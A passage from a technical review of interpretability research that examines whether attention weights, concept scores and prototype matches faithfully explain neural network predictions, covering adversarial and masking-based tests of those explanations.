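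They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance. The first, the gradient, is the effect in the last formula. The second, leave-one-out, is the TVD between the outputs with and without the word. For each text and each measure, they ranked the words by attention and by that measure, then computed Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

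In the BiLSTMs, the average $\tau$ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 for gradients and from 0.05 to 0.44 for leave-one-out, depending on the task and the class. On the IMDb film reviews it was 0.37 for gradients, which means that attention and the gradient put about two thirds of word pairs in the same order, compared with half by chance. In the averaging encoder, attention correlated much more strongly with the gradient, with values from 0.48 to 0.84. Some of that correlation arises because the encoder's gradients contain the attention weight as a factor.

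A long review has many unimportant words whose ranking is mostly noise, which lowers $\tau$. Jain and Wallace reply that this noise should equally lower the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out. But on every task except the one on sentence pairs, those two measures agreed better with each other than either did with attention. They concede that attention might agree well with these measures on the few most important words.

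Next they replaced the weights. In the simpler test, they shuffled a text's weights at random 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. Their main example is a review in which "waste" had a high weight and the model gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Shuffling changed this probability by a median of 0.006. Across the tasks, they found many texts in which one word had a very large weight but shuffling still changed the output very little.

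In the other version, an optimiser looked for the weights for each text that had the largest JSD from the originals while keeping the TVD within 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, the JSD came close to its maximum of 0.69. In the "waste" review, the optimiser found weights that highlight "was" and leave the prediction at 0.01.

The diabetes task was the exception. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output substantially, and the search found only alternative weights that differed modestly from the originals. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the notes are near-certain signs of diabetes, so moving attention off them changes the prediction sharply. Notes without the diagnosis have no such words, and their weights could change with little effect on the output.

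Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the model's own attention module might be very unlikely to produce the weights they found.

### Zeroing the largest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim about attention, only that the weights rank the hidden states, rather than the words, by importance. Their classifiers sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics and predicted the ratings of film, Amazon and Yelp reviews. For each text, they set one or more weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to one, and reran the predictor. Without the rescaling, the weighted sum of hidden states would shrink towards zero, and the predictor would receive a vector unlike any in its training.

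Zeroing the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than zeroing a random one. In the exceptions, the two weights tended to be close in size. Both results are evidence that attention weights reflect importance, but many of the differences in effect were tiny, even where the largest weight exceeded the random one by 0.4. In the recurrent models that attend to whole sentences, zeroing the largest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9 to 14% of texts, although these models typically had ten or fewer sentences to attend to.

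The worked example behaves in the same way. Removing the state with 90% of the weight leaves a logit of 1.9, and the probability goes from 0.880 to 0.870. In general, removing state $i$ changes the logit by

$$\frac{\alpha_i}{1 - \alpha_i}\,(z - c_i)$$

so a heavily weighted state matters only if it differs from the weighted average of them all. A small effect is therefore not always a fault in the weights. If five sentences of a question are about football, removing one should not change the topic. Serrano and Smith offer this as a partial explanation but still find the figures surprising for so few sentences.

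Serrano and Smith then removed states one at a time, from the largest attention weight down, until the predicted class changed. If the weights rank importance well, no other order should change the prediction with far fewer removals. Ordering the states by gradient often did so. This gradient measures how the output responds to slightly more weight on a state, so it depends on what the state contributes as well as on its current weight. In each of the 16 models with an encoder, the texts on which the gradient order was faster outnumbered those on which the attention order was faster by at least 1.6 to 1. The gradient order only has to show that removing a smaller set of states can change the prediction, and Serrano and Smith do not claim that it is the best possible order.

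Their comparison of encoders is the best evidence that mixing is the cause. They trained models with a recurrent encoder, with a convolutional encoder that combines only neighbouring words, and with no encoder. When attention covered all the words of a text, the recurrent models' answers often didn't change until a very large share of the states had been removed. The convolutional models' answers changed much earlier, and those of the models without an encoder changed earlier still. Without an encoder, the attention order was generally at least as good as the gradient order. However, the models that attended to words were about 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate without their recurrent encoder.

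### Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found Jain and Wallace's weak correlations convincing but objected to the replaced weights. An attention module computes its weights from the hidden states, using parameters trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace cut this connection and chose new weights for each text separately. They did not find a model that would produce those weights.

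The search for replacement weights also had a great deal of freedom. An average IMDb review has 179 tokens, and the model outputs a single number. Requiring the 179 weights to sum to one and leave that number unchanged still lets them vary in 177 dimensions, as long as none becomes negative. It would be surprising if a search of that space found no alternative weights. On the questions about news articles, where the model has to pick one name out of many, randomly shuffling the weights was much less likely to leave the output unchanged.

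Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests that either keep the weights tied to a trained model or compare them with a fair baseline. They ran the tests on the same kind of BiLSTM, using six of the seven two-class tasks.

**Uniform weights.** "Attention is not not Explanation" compared networks trained with learned attention weights to the same networks trained with every weight fixed at the same value. The comparison used F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine the share of positive cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. Fixing the weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on a task about types of anemia, and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDb. The score fell by less than 0.01 on two news-topic tasks and on single sentences from film reviews (the SST dataset). The paper comments that "attention is not explanation if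 you don't need it". It dropped the two news tasks and kept SST as a borderline case.

This weakens part of the original evidence, because the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study, 0.08 and 0.13, came from one of the dropped tasks, telling hockey posts from baseball posts. But dropping the task doesn't help someone reading a heat map from such a model, because the model would have done as well without the weights the map shows.

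Training starts from random parameters, so two runs give slightly different models. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models per task with different seeds and measured how much their attention differed from the original's. It differed surprisingly little on SST, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there look unusual. On diabetes notes without the diagnosis, the weights varied widely from seed to seed, so a large JSD is not unusual for that class. This gives hospitals a separate reason for caution, because retraining the classifier could change which words are highlighted in the notes of a patient without diabetes, even if the prediction stays the same.

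**A trained adversary.** To meet their own objection, they trained a second model $a$ to match the predictions of the original model $b$ while moving its attention away, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda\, \text{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives the adversary more reward for attention weights that differ from the original model's. One set of parameters now has to work for every text. This aim is less demanding than training attention to hide a chosen word, since the adversary's weights only have to differ from the original.

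Such models exist for all four remaining tasks, where the adversary kept its F1 score level with the original's at an average JSD above 0.4. On IMDb, with a larger $\lambda$, the JSD reached 0.691, almost the maximum, and the score was still 0.888. On diabetes, the score at a JSD of 0.646 was 0.690, below the score for uniform weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter grant that most of their results support the claim that attention is easy to manipulate, but they say the text-by-text search exaggerated how easy it is, since it changed attention more for the same change in output. For a review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", that search put all the weight on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread its weight over several.

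**Weights reused in a simpler model.** Finally, they built a network that processes each word separately and gave it attention weights taken from other models. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table gives the F1 scores, with the adversary's own scores added for comparison.

| | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
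| Simple network, weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, weights from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Simple network, weights from the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |
| The adversary itself | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |

On every task, the simple network did better with the original BiLSTM's weights than with equal weights or weights it learned itself. The BiLSTM's weights therefore pick out words that are informative even without context, which is strong evidence that ordinary training produces meaningful attention weights. The simple network did much worse with the adversary's weights, except on anemia. Wiegreffe and Pinter suggest that a few highly informative words in the anemia notes kept the adversary from shifting its attention as far as it did on the other tasks.

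The last two rows also leave open how much the original BiLSTM relied on its attention weights. On IMDb, the adversary classified reviews as well as the original did, even though its weights harmed the simple network more than equal weights did. A BiLSTM can evidently predict well without sensible weights because its hidden states already contain the evidence. The simple network lacks those states and depends heavily on its weights. The weights' usefulness there therefore does not show that the original BiLSTM relied on them as much, and on IMDb its score fell by only 0.023 without them.

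### Must a faithful explanation be the only one that fits?

Jain and Wallace's argument from the two sets of weights assumes that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject this assumption. They hold that attention provides one explanation and was never meant to provide the only one, so finding a second does not make the first false.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter defend non-unique explanations mainly for people who want a plausible account, and they say judging plausibility requires asking people. They accept uniqueness as a meaningful requirement for someone who wants to know how the inputs led to the output, and think their own adversaries should make that person hesitate. Jain and Wallace allow that a text may contain several sufficient reasons, but they want the model to highlight all of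 them.

Uniqueness is too strict as a general rule. A review might contain both "dreadful" and "boring", either of which is enough for a negative verdict. If the encoder keeps the words separate, swapping their attention weights changes almost nothing. A heat map that highlights "dreadful" still correctly shows that this word supplied most of the weighted sum. It is wrong only if someone takes it to mean that the verdict would have been different without that word.

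In a BiLSTM, the same swap can also succeed because the state at "was" carries information from "waste", which may be the only reason that state is negative. The alternative heat map then highlights "was" even though the verdict still depends on "waste", and the original heat map could be misplaced in the same way. Replacing the weights can't distinguish this case from the review with two sufficient words, since the output doesn't change in either, but deleting words from the text can. In that review, the verdict changes only when both words are deleted. In the BiLSTM, deleting "was" should have no effect and deleting "waste" should matter, whatever weight either of them had.

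The existence of alternative weights refutes the claim that the output depended on the highlighted word, unless someone has checked that dependence separately, but it does not by itself refute the heat map.

### Interventions on language models in 2026

All these experiments used classifiers with attention just before the predictor, and even among the older models the results depended on the task. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that attention weights were essential to explaining the model's reasoning in tasks with a pair of texts. Serrano and Smith warned that their test would be too coarse for a language model, because almost any change to the weights might alter the next word.

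A Transformer also has far more attention weights to examine. LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, has 16 layers with 32 attention heads each, so it produces 512 sets of attention weights at every position. From the second layer on, these weights apply to hidden states in which earlier layers have already mixed information from different positions.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, shifted the attention of four such models during inference to test the idea that articles, prepositions and punctuation act as relays that help a model retain earlier context. They added a fixed bonus to the raw attention score of each of these tokens, in every head and layer. With the largest bonus, the average weight on such a token five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B and from 0.0112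 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. These are relative increases of 16% and 24%, but absolute increases of only 0.0018 and 0.0027, where total attention sums to 1.

If attention to these tokens kept the context available, the models should have improved. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 percentage points, but in only two runs. OPT-1.3B gained 1.6 points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and lost 0.3 at 40 to 90, which Dangal and Shakya count as roughly zero overall. They conclude that average attention mostly reflects the computation and does not drive it, and that these tokens contribute through the contents of their hidden states.

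The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that the predicted benefit of more attention to these particular tokens did not appear. It confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, so at 40 to 90 tokens the bonus may have shifted attention very little. OPT-1.3B had significant changes in both directions, so its output did respond to the weights.

Dangal and Shakya also argue that how steeply attention falls with distance is unrelated to how well a model retrieves a fact from earlier in the text, but their main evidence does not support this. They compared two models at a distance of 80 tokens, where average attention was 89.7% lower than at five tokens in LLaMA-3.2-1B and 81.7% lower in OPT-1.3B. OPT-1.3B ranked the right name above three distractors in 84% of trials, and LLaMA-3.2-1B did so in 58.5%. LLaMA-3.2-1B had the steeper fall in attention and the worse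 retrieval, as one would expect if attention mattered, but two models are too few to settle the question either way.

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies cases where a language model uses a word that its instructions forbid, a failure that attention might be expected to explain. In the cases with the strongest pull towards the word, its mention in the instruction received an average weight of 0.011 when the model failed and 0.012 when it obeyed. The words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. A heat map would thus look the same before a success and a failure. However, these weights are averaged over heads, which could hide a few heads that behave differently.

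Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, changed what a word contributes without changing the attention formula. They first measured a word's influence by deleting it. In one example, removing "and" from the preceding text lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, and the model output "significant" instead. For each problem they then took the most influential prompt word that the model had labelled irrelevant, and set its stored key and value vectors to zero in every layer. A head uses the key to compute the raw score and adds the value to its weighted sum. Accuracy rose on average in all four models, by up to 8.9 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark.

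The edit shows how much a word's attention weight can differ from its contribution. A key of zero gives a raw score of zero, which exponentiates to one, so the word still receives a share of the attention. Because its value is also zero, that share adds nothing to the sum. A heat map of the edited model would highlight a word that no longer contributes anything through that route. Jiang and colleagues point out that the edit doesn't remove the word entirely, because later words of the prompt had already absorbed information about it.

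Other researchers remove whole heads. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review this work in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. They report that most of the 144 heads in BERT, an early Transformer, made little difference when researchers removed them one at a time. They warn that two heads may do the same job, in which case removing both has a large effect even though removing either one alone has little. This is the same problem that the two similar hidden states posed.

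The reasons behind the 2019 results therefore apply to Transformers more clearly than the results themselves do. An attention weight still sets a mixed state's share of a sum, and other states or heads can still supply the same evidence. It is less certain that a language model would give the same output under radically different weights, because Dangal and Shakya applied one fixed bonus and did not search for the most distant weights that preserve the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies to the bonus, because the models were not trained with it. A fairer counterpart to Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary would be a language model trained with the bonus, so that its other parameters could adapt to it.

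## Checking whether the explanation survives small changes to the input

A tester makes a small change to the input, such as swapping a word for a synonym or slightly shifting some pixels, then runs the model again and compares the new prediction and readout with the originals. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to replacing attention weights does not apply to this test, because the model computes the new readout itself.

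### Four possible outcomes

| | Readout stays the same | Readout changes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction stays the same | The explanation is stable, but a readout that never reacts to anything would also pass | The model may have reached the same answer by another route, or the readout may have little to do with the answer |
| Prediction changes | Something outside the readout changed the answer | The readout may be tracking a real change in the model's reasoning, even if the model is fragile |

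If a predictor receives only concept scores, its prediction can change only if a score changes, though a tiny change can be enough in a borderline case. In a classifier with attention, the prediction can change even if the attention weights stay at 0.9 and 0.1, because the hidden states they multiply can change. The heat map shows only the weights, so it would not show what changed the prediction.

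A readout that changes while the prediction stays the same isn't necessarily unfaithful, though researchers usually count this as a failure. Suppose someone softens "dreadful" to "weak" in the review that also contains "boring". If the prediction stays the same but the model now relies on "boring", the heat map should shift to that word. One test is to run the changed input with the old readout in place. If the output is the same with either readout, the difference between them didn't affect this prediction, as with Jain and Wallace's alternative attention weights.

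### Self-explaining networks and the local Lipschitz ratio

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, tried to build stability into the model. They started from linear regression, which multiplies each feature by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results. Their self-explaining network keeps the sum but computes both parts from the input:

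$$f(x) = \theta(x)^\top h(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

The score $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present, and the coefficient $\theta_i(x)$ sets how much that concept counts for this input. On images, the network learns its own concepts, and each one is shown to people as the few training images that score highest on it. In a digit classifier, one concept seemed to stand for the diagonal strokes found mostly in 7s.

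If the coefficients could change freely, the formula would explain very little, because the network could produce any output by choosing new coefficients for each image. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore require them to change slowly around any input $x_0$:

$$\|\theta(x) - \theta(x_0)\| \le L\, \|h(x) - h(x_0)\|$$

for some constant $L$ and every $x$ close enough to $x_0$. Within that neighbourhood, a person can treat the model as an ordinary linear one. A penalty during training encourages this. When the input changes, the output can change because the concept scores move or because the coefficients do, and the penalty is the size of the coefficients' part.

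To measure stability, they search the neighbourhood of an input for the point $x'$ that gives the largest ratio:

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\|\theta(x) - \theta(x')\|}{\|h(x) - h(x')\|}$$

This is the local Lipschitz ratio, and a small value means the coefficients are stable. The table uses invented numbers to show the ratio for three altered versions of one input to a network with two concepts.

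| | Concept scores | Coefficients | Output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 0.8, 0.1 | 2.0, 2.0 | 1.80 | |
| Coefficients barely move | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.0, 1.9 | 1.98 | 1.0 |
| Coefficients jump | 0.8, 0.2 | 2.5, −1.0 | 1.80 | 30.4 |
| Concept scores swap | 0.1, 0.8 | 2.0, 2.0 | 1.80 | 0 |

When the coefficients jump, the output stays the same, but the second concept now counts against it instead of for it. The ratio of 30.4 correctly flags this. When the concept scores swap, the explanation changes just as much, but the ratio is zero because the coefficients did not move. The ratio measures only how fast the coefficients change relative to the concepts, so it misses rapid changes in the concepts relative to the image. For a given change in the coefficients, a larger change in the concepts makes the ratio smaller.

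The design worked for the coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found their networks consistently more stable than the post-hoc methods they tested. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell only slightly, from 99.11% without the penalty to 98.7% with the strongest penalty they tried.

### Moving the concepts instead of the coefficients

Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, attacked the concepts, which the ratio leaves out. They searched for changes to images of digits that altered the concepts but not the predicted digit, allowing each pixel to change by at most 0.3 (nearly a third of the range, if pixels run from 0 to 1).

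Their self-explaining network had 12 concepts. In one case, they altered an image of a 9 to move its concept scores towards those of a 2. The image still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as one, but a person reading the concepts would have seen something close to the explanation for a 2. Across the test set, the altered images were typically closer in concept scores to an image of a different digit than ordinary images were to their nearest neighbour of the same digit. The coefficients mostly stayed the same, as promised.

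Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to respond as they would to an image of a 2, and they leave open why this didn't happen. A likely reason is that a separate network computes the coefficients directly from the image, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola deliberately gave that network most of the model's capacity. If the concept scores resemble those of a 2 and the answer is still 9, the coefficients probably carry much of the information about the digit, which someone who reads only the concepts would miss.

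Zheng and colleagues also tested an early prototype network with 15 prototypes, whose readout is the distance from the image to each prototype. Altering the images changed these distances substantially, even though the network is perfectly stable by its Lipschitz ratio. That ratio is always zero because the network's coefficients are the same for every input. One image of a 2 was 0.23 from its nearest prototype, also a 2. After the attack, that distance was 1.29 and the nearest prototype was a 0, at 0.94, but the network still classified the image as a 2. Before the attack, nearly all test images were closer to the prototypes of their own digit than to those of any other. Afterwards, the distances to same-digit and other-digit prototypes had almost the same distribution. The prototypes never changed, unlike those in Baniecki and Biecek's bird classifier.

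The last layer still computes its answer from the 15 distances, so the readout is faithful in that narrow sense. But the layer combines all 15, while a person takes the closest prototype as the reason for the answer. The attack shows that this reading can be wrong even when every displayed distance is correct.

### Concept scores that no longer match the picture

Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, similarly attacked concept bottlenecks. They searched for small changes to an image that would erase a concept the model had detected, add one it had not, or do both, without changing the prediction. They used the bird and knee x-ray tasks of Koh and colleagues, plus handwritten digits with 12 concepts such as "contains a curved line". They attacked 500 random images from each test set, skipping those where the model's answer was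 already wrong or its concept scores were already poor. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) credits them with the first study of this kind.

The table gives the share of targeted concepts that were erased. The x-ray concepts are scored by degree rather than as present or absent, so a concept counted as erased if its score changed by more than 2.

| | Digits | Birds | Knee x-rays |
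|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and predictor trained together | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Concepts trained first, then the predictor | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Robust training | 18% | 23% | 1% |

An ordinary attack that ignored the concept scores erased at most 4% of concepts in the models whose parts were trained together, which suggests that concepts rarely disappear unless an attack targets them. The size of the input changes is partly unclear because the limits for digits and x-rays are given without units. But the step size and number of steps imply that no pixel in the erasure attacks changed by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

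Sinha and colleagues argue that concepts trained together with the predictor are easier to attack because they pick up accidental correlations with the classes. The erasure results fit this, but their results from attacking all the x-ray concepts at once do not. That attack moved the scores by 1.06 on average in the model trained in two stages and by 0.57 in the model whose concepts and predictor were trained together.

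As with the prototype distances, the predictor does compute the severity grade from the altered scores, so the explanation correctly describes the last stage of the model even though it is wrong about the knee. Because the grade doesn't change, a doctor can't tell from it that the scores are wrong. Sinha and colleagues point out that a doctor who sees a high score for a bone spur might prescribe drugs or even surgery for something that isn't there.

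To make the model robust, they altered the training images to maximize the concept errors, then trained it to score the concepts correctly anyway. This blocked most erasures, but the share of misclassified birds rose from 19% in the model trained in one piece to 28%, and the x-ray error rose from 0.38 to 0.45. That is a large increase on the bird task, where concept bottlenecks had otherwise performed nearly as well as a standard network. The 2025 survey lists later designs, including CoLiDR and SupCBM, that still lack robustness to such changes.

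None of these attacks deliberately changes what is in the picture. When the content might change, a tester needs to know whether a concept score moved because the bird really looks different. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) used an image generator with its own controls for concepts such as wing colour. This let them count how many concepts changed in the generator and separately measure how far the classifier's concept scores moved. On birds, changes in the predicted species followed the movement of the scores more closely than the number of changed concepts. A bottleneck can ignore changes in concepts that don't matter for the task.

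Zhang and colleagues also compared the bottleneck with a standard classifier. On birds, the bottleneck changed its prediction more often at every strength of alteration, but only the difference with five concepts swapped at once remained statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. On a dataset with ten broad classes, both models were almost perfectly stable. Some earlier work had found bottlenecks more robust than ordinary networks, in apparent conflict with Sinha and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues explain that the earlier work measured changes in the predicted class, while Sinha and colleagues measured changes in the concepts. A user can infer little about the stability of the concept scores from a stable prediction.

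### Training attention to be stable

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SEAT*, tried to train stability into attention weights. SEAT stands for "stable and explainable attention". It replaces a model's ordinary weights $w$ with new weights $\tilde{w}$ that have to meet three conditions for every input $x$:

$$D_1\big(y(x,\tilde{w}),\, y(x,w)\big) \le \gamma, \qquad V_k(\tilde{w}, w) \ge \beta,$$

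$$D_2\big(y(x,\tilde{w}),\, y(x,\tilde{w}+\delta)\big) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } \|\delta\| \le R$$

Here $y(x,w)$ is the model's output with weights $w$, and $D_1$ and $D_2$ measure the distance between two outputs. The first condition keeps the predictions close to the original ones. In the second, $V_k$ is the share of the $k$ highest-weighted words that are the same under the old and new weights, so the new heat map must highlight mostly the same words. The third requires the prediction to stay nearly the same when someone adds a small disturbance $\delta$ to the weights. Training minimises a sum of three terms, one for each condition.

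The third condition concerns changes to the weights, not the input. Hu and colleagues reason that a synonym or a different random seed acts like noise on the weights, so resisting such noise should protect against every source of instability. Their ideal is $\alpha = 0$ with no limit on $R$. But then no change to the weights could alter the prediction, which is the insensitivity that Jain and Wallace treated as evidence against attention.

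SEAT works very well by its own measures. In one test, Hu and colleagues replaced one word in each text with its closest synonym and compared the attention weights of BERT-based classifiers before and after. With ordinary attention, the average Jensen-Shannon divergence ranged from 0.315 to 0.628 across four datasets, out of a maximum of 0.69. With SEAT, it was never above 0.000011. Predictions also changed much less, and the F1 scores were within 0.005 of the originals on three datasets and higher on the fourth.

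A sharp heat map that stays on the right words would produce a JSD that small, but so would weights that are almost equal for every word, whatever the text. Those almost equal weights could still rank the words in the right order.

Hu and colleagues also measured how removing words changes the prediction. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the highest-ranked words, and sufficiency measures how close the prediction stays to the original with only those words left. SEAT scored better than six alternatives, and Hu and colleagues conclude that more stable attention is also more faithful. That conclusion depends on whether scores from removing words can be compared between models.

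### What masking scores measure

Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Faithful to Whom?*, argue that in general they cannot. They studied a "fidelity" score, for which the tester replaces words with a placeholder, starting with the most important, until the predicted class changes. If text $k$ has $N_k$ words and the class changes after $C_k$ replacements, the score over $K$ texts is

$$\text{Fidelity} = 1 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{C_k}{N_k}$$

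A high score is supposed to mean that the explanation identified the words that mattered. A text whose class never changes gets the worst possible score, as if every word had been needed.

Two Transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, were about equally good at spotting toxic Wikipedia comments, with F1 scores of 0.903 and 0.907. Their fidelity scores were 0.304 and 0.118, although the same method was used to rank the words for both. The difference arose largely because RoBERTa never changed its answer on 86% of the comments as words were deleted, compared with 9% for BERT. But about 91% of the comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa therefore got a lower fidelity score for correctly keeping its answer.

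Masking can therefore resemble an adversarial attack, in which someone alters a text to change the predicted class without changing the correct one. A model that resists the attack looks less interpretable when tested by masking.

Masked texts are also unlike anything the model saw in training. In a review containing the words "The beautiful images and solemn words", masking the three most important words lowered the probability of a positive review from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking two more left only "words" and raised the probability to 94.8%, though no reader would call the result more positive. Crothers and colleagues found that masking just two words in short film reviews moved the model's internal representations far from those of real reviews, and models differ in how they behave on such inputs.

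Training for robustness can shift fidelity scores unpredictably. When Crothers and colleagues trained BERT on attacked texts from a dataset of online comments, its fidelity on ordinary comments rose from 0.103 to between 0.321 and 0.805, depending on the attack. On film reviews, the same procedure hardly changed fidelity. This weakens the case for SEAT, because several of the methods it was compared with were separate models trained against attacks. The comparison with ordinary attention is more reliable to the extent that the rest of the model stayed the same.

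Crothers and colleagues still accept masking as a way to compare several explanations of one model. Even in these comparisons, a method can gain an advantage by keeping more words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) reports this problem in a newer test for language models that write text one token at a time. The test keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to its importance score, instead of removing whole groups of words. A method that assigns higher scores therefore keeps more of the text. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and reached a sufficiency of 0.132, while established methods kept 8 to 21 words and scored between 0.032 and 0.089.

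Their correction raises every score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each text and method so that the average probability of keeping a word equals a fixed target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

where $m$ is the number of words. Scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, for instance, keep 1.1 of three words on average. With $\alpha = 0.5$ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which keep 1.6 words in the same order of importance. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and summarise each method by the area under the resulting curve.

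With this correction, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency in both language models Huang and Chan tested. Attention weights from the last layer clearly beat random scores on sufficiency, but on comprehensiveness they were slightly better than random in one model and slightly worse in the other. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words. Huang and Chan can't say whether this is because the methods misrank the top words or because the models need more context to do the task at all.

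The correction equalises how much text each method keeps, but the altered texts are still unnatural because the test sets the vectors of removed words to zero, a limitation Huang and Chan acknowledge. The test also compares explanation methods within one model, so it cannot show that one model is more interpretable than another.

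## Checking whether a model can be trained to show a false explanation

A tester can also change the trained model itself, as Wiegreffe and Pinter did with their adversary. Prototype networks are a clearer case than attention because their explanations are pictures, which seem easy to check by eye.

### How a prototype network classifies an image

ProtoPNet, the bird classifier of Chen and colleagues, first uses an ordinary image encoder to turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of vectors. Each vector, called a latent patch, stands for one region of the photograph. The network also stores 2,000 prototypes, 10 for each of 200 species, which are vectors of the same length as the latent patches.

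To measure how strongly prototype $p_j$ is present, the network compares it with all 49 latent patches and keeps the highest similarity:

$$s_j = \max_{z} \, \log \frac{\|z - p_j\|^2 + 1}{\|z - p_j\|^2 + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. A smaller distance gives a higher score. If $\epsilon$ is negligible, the score of 3.954 for the clay-colored sparrow's head corresponds to a distance of about 0.14, and the score of 1.447 for the Brewer's sparrow to about 0.55.

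The last layer computes a score for each species $k$ as a weighted sum of the prototype similarities, $\sum_j w_{kj} s_j$. Training starts with a weight of 1 for the species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others, and a later stage adjusts these weights. Because the layer is linear, multiplying a similarity by its weight gives exactly how much that prototype contributed to the score.

During the first stage, training pulls at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of the right species and pushes all patches away from the prototypes of other species. At this point a prototype is only a point in the latent space, the space of vectors that the encoder computes, and there is no picture to go with it. Chen and colleagues therefore replace each prototype with its nearest training patch, a step called projection:

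$$p_j \leftarrow \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{Z}_j} \|z - p_j\|$$

The set $\mathcal{Z}_j$ contains every latent patch from the training photographs of that prototype's species. Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on how much this step can lower the correct species' score, provided the prototypes move only a short distance.

The review *This looks like what?* (2025) lists three reasons people consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: the last layer is a simple linear model, the decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The first two are true by design, but the third depends on the encoder. Chen and colleagues argue that a high score means a latent patch is close to the prototype, which "in turn means" that the photograph contains a similar concept. The formula guarantees that closeness, but whether it implies a similar concept is an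 empirical question about the encoder.

### Close vectors and similar pictures

In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) tested this claim. For the explanations to make sense to people, people should see patches as similar if the network scores them as similar, and vice versa. The researchers trained three ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, each with a different encoder, and found failures in both directions.

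For the first direction, they took correctly classified photographs in which the network had matched a prototype to a sensible place, such as a head to a head. They then added noise, too faint for people to see, to move the match elsewhere. In one example, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher similarity than it had originally given the head. It still predicted the correct species. Baniecki and Biecek credit Hoffmann and colleagues with first questioning whether prototype networks are inherently interpretable. However, Zheng and colleagues had already shifted the distances in an earlier design by altering images of digits.

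The experiment for the second direction used JPEG compression instead of specially crafted noise. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, which left faint marks. Something similar could happen by accident when a dataset combines photographs from several sources. The researchers then gave the network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs, which look almost identical to a person. Without the compression marks, the similarity to the top prototype dropped sharply, and accuracy fell too. The network had evidently learned to use the marks to recognise those species, but its explanations still paired one part of a bird with another and did not show that compression mattered.

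Hoffmann and colleagues consider the compression result more relevant in practice, since lighting, zoom and the choice of camera or scanner also leave traces in images. They worry more about medical images than about birds, because confusing a stomach with a head is an obvious mistake, while the equivalent mistake in a scan is much harder to spot. They don't reject prototype networks, whose decisions they describe as usually understandable. They found that training on altered images made the networks more robust but somewhat less accurate.

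### Bird species explained with pictures of cars

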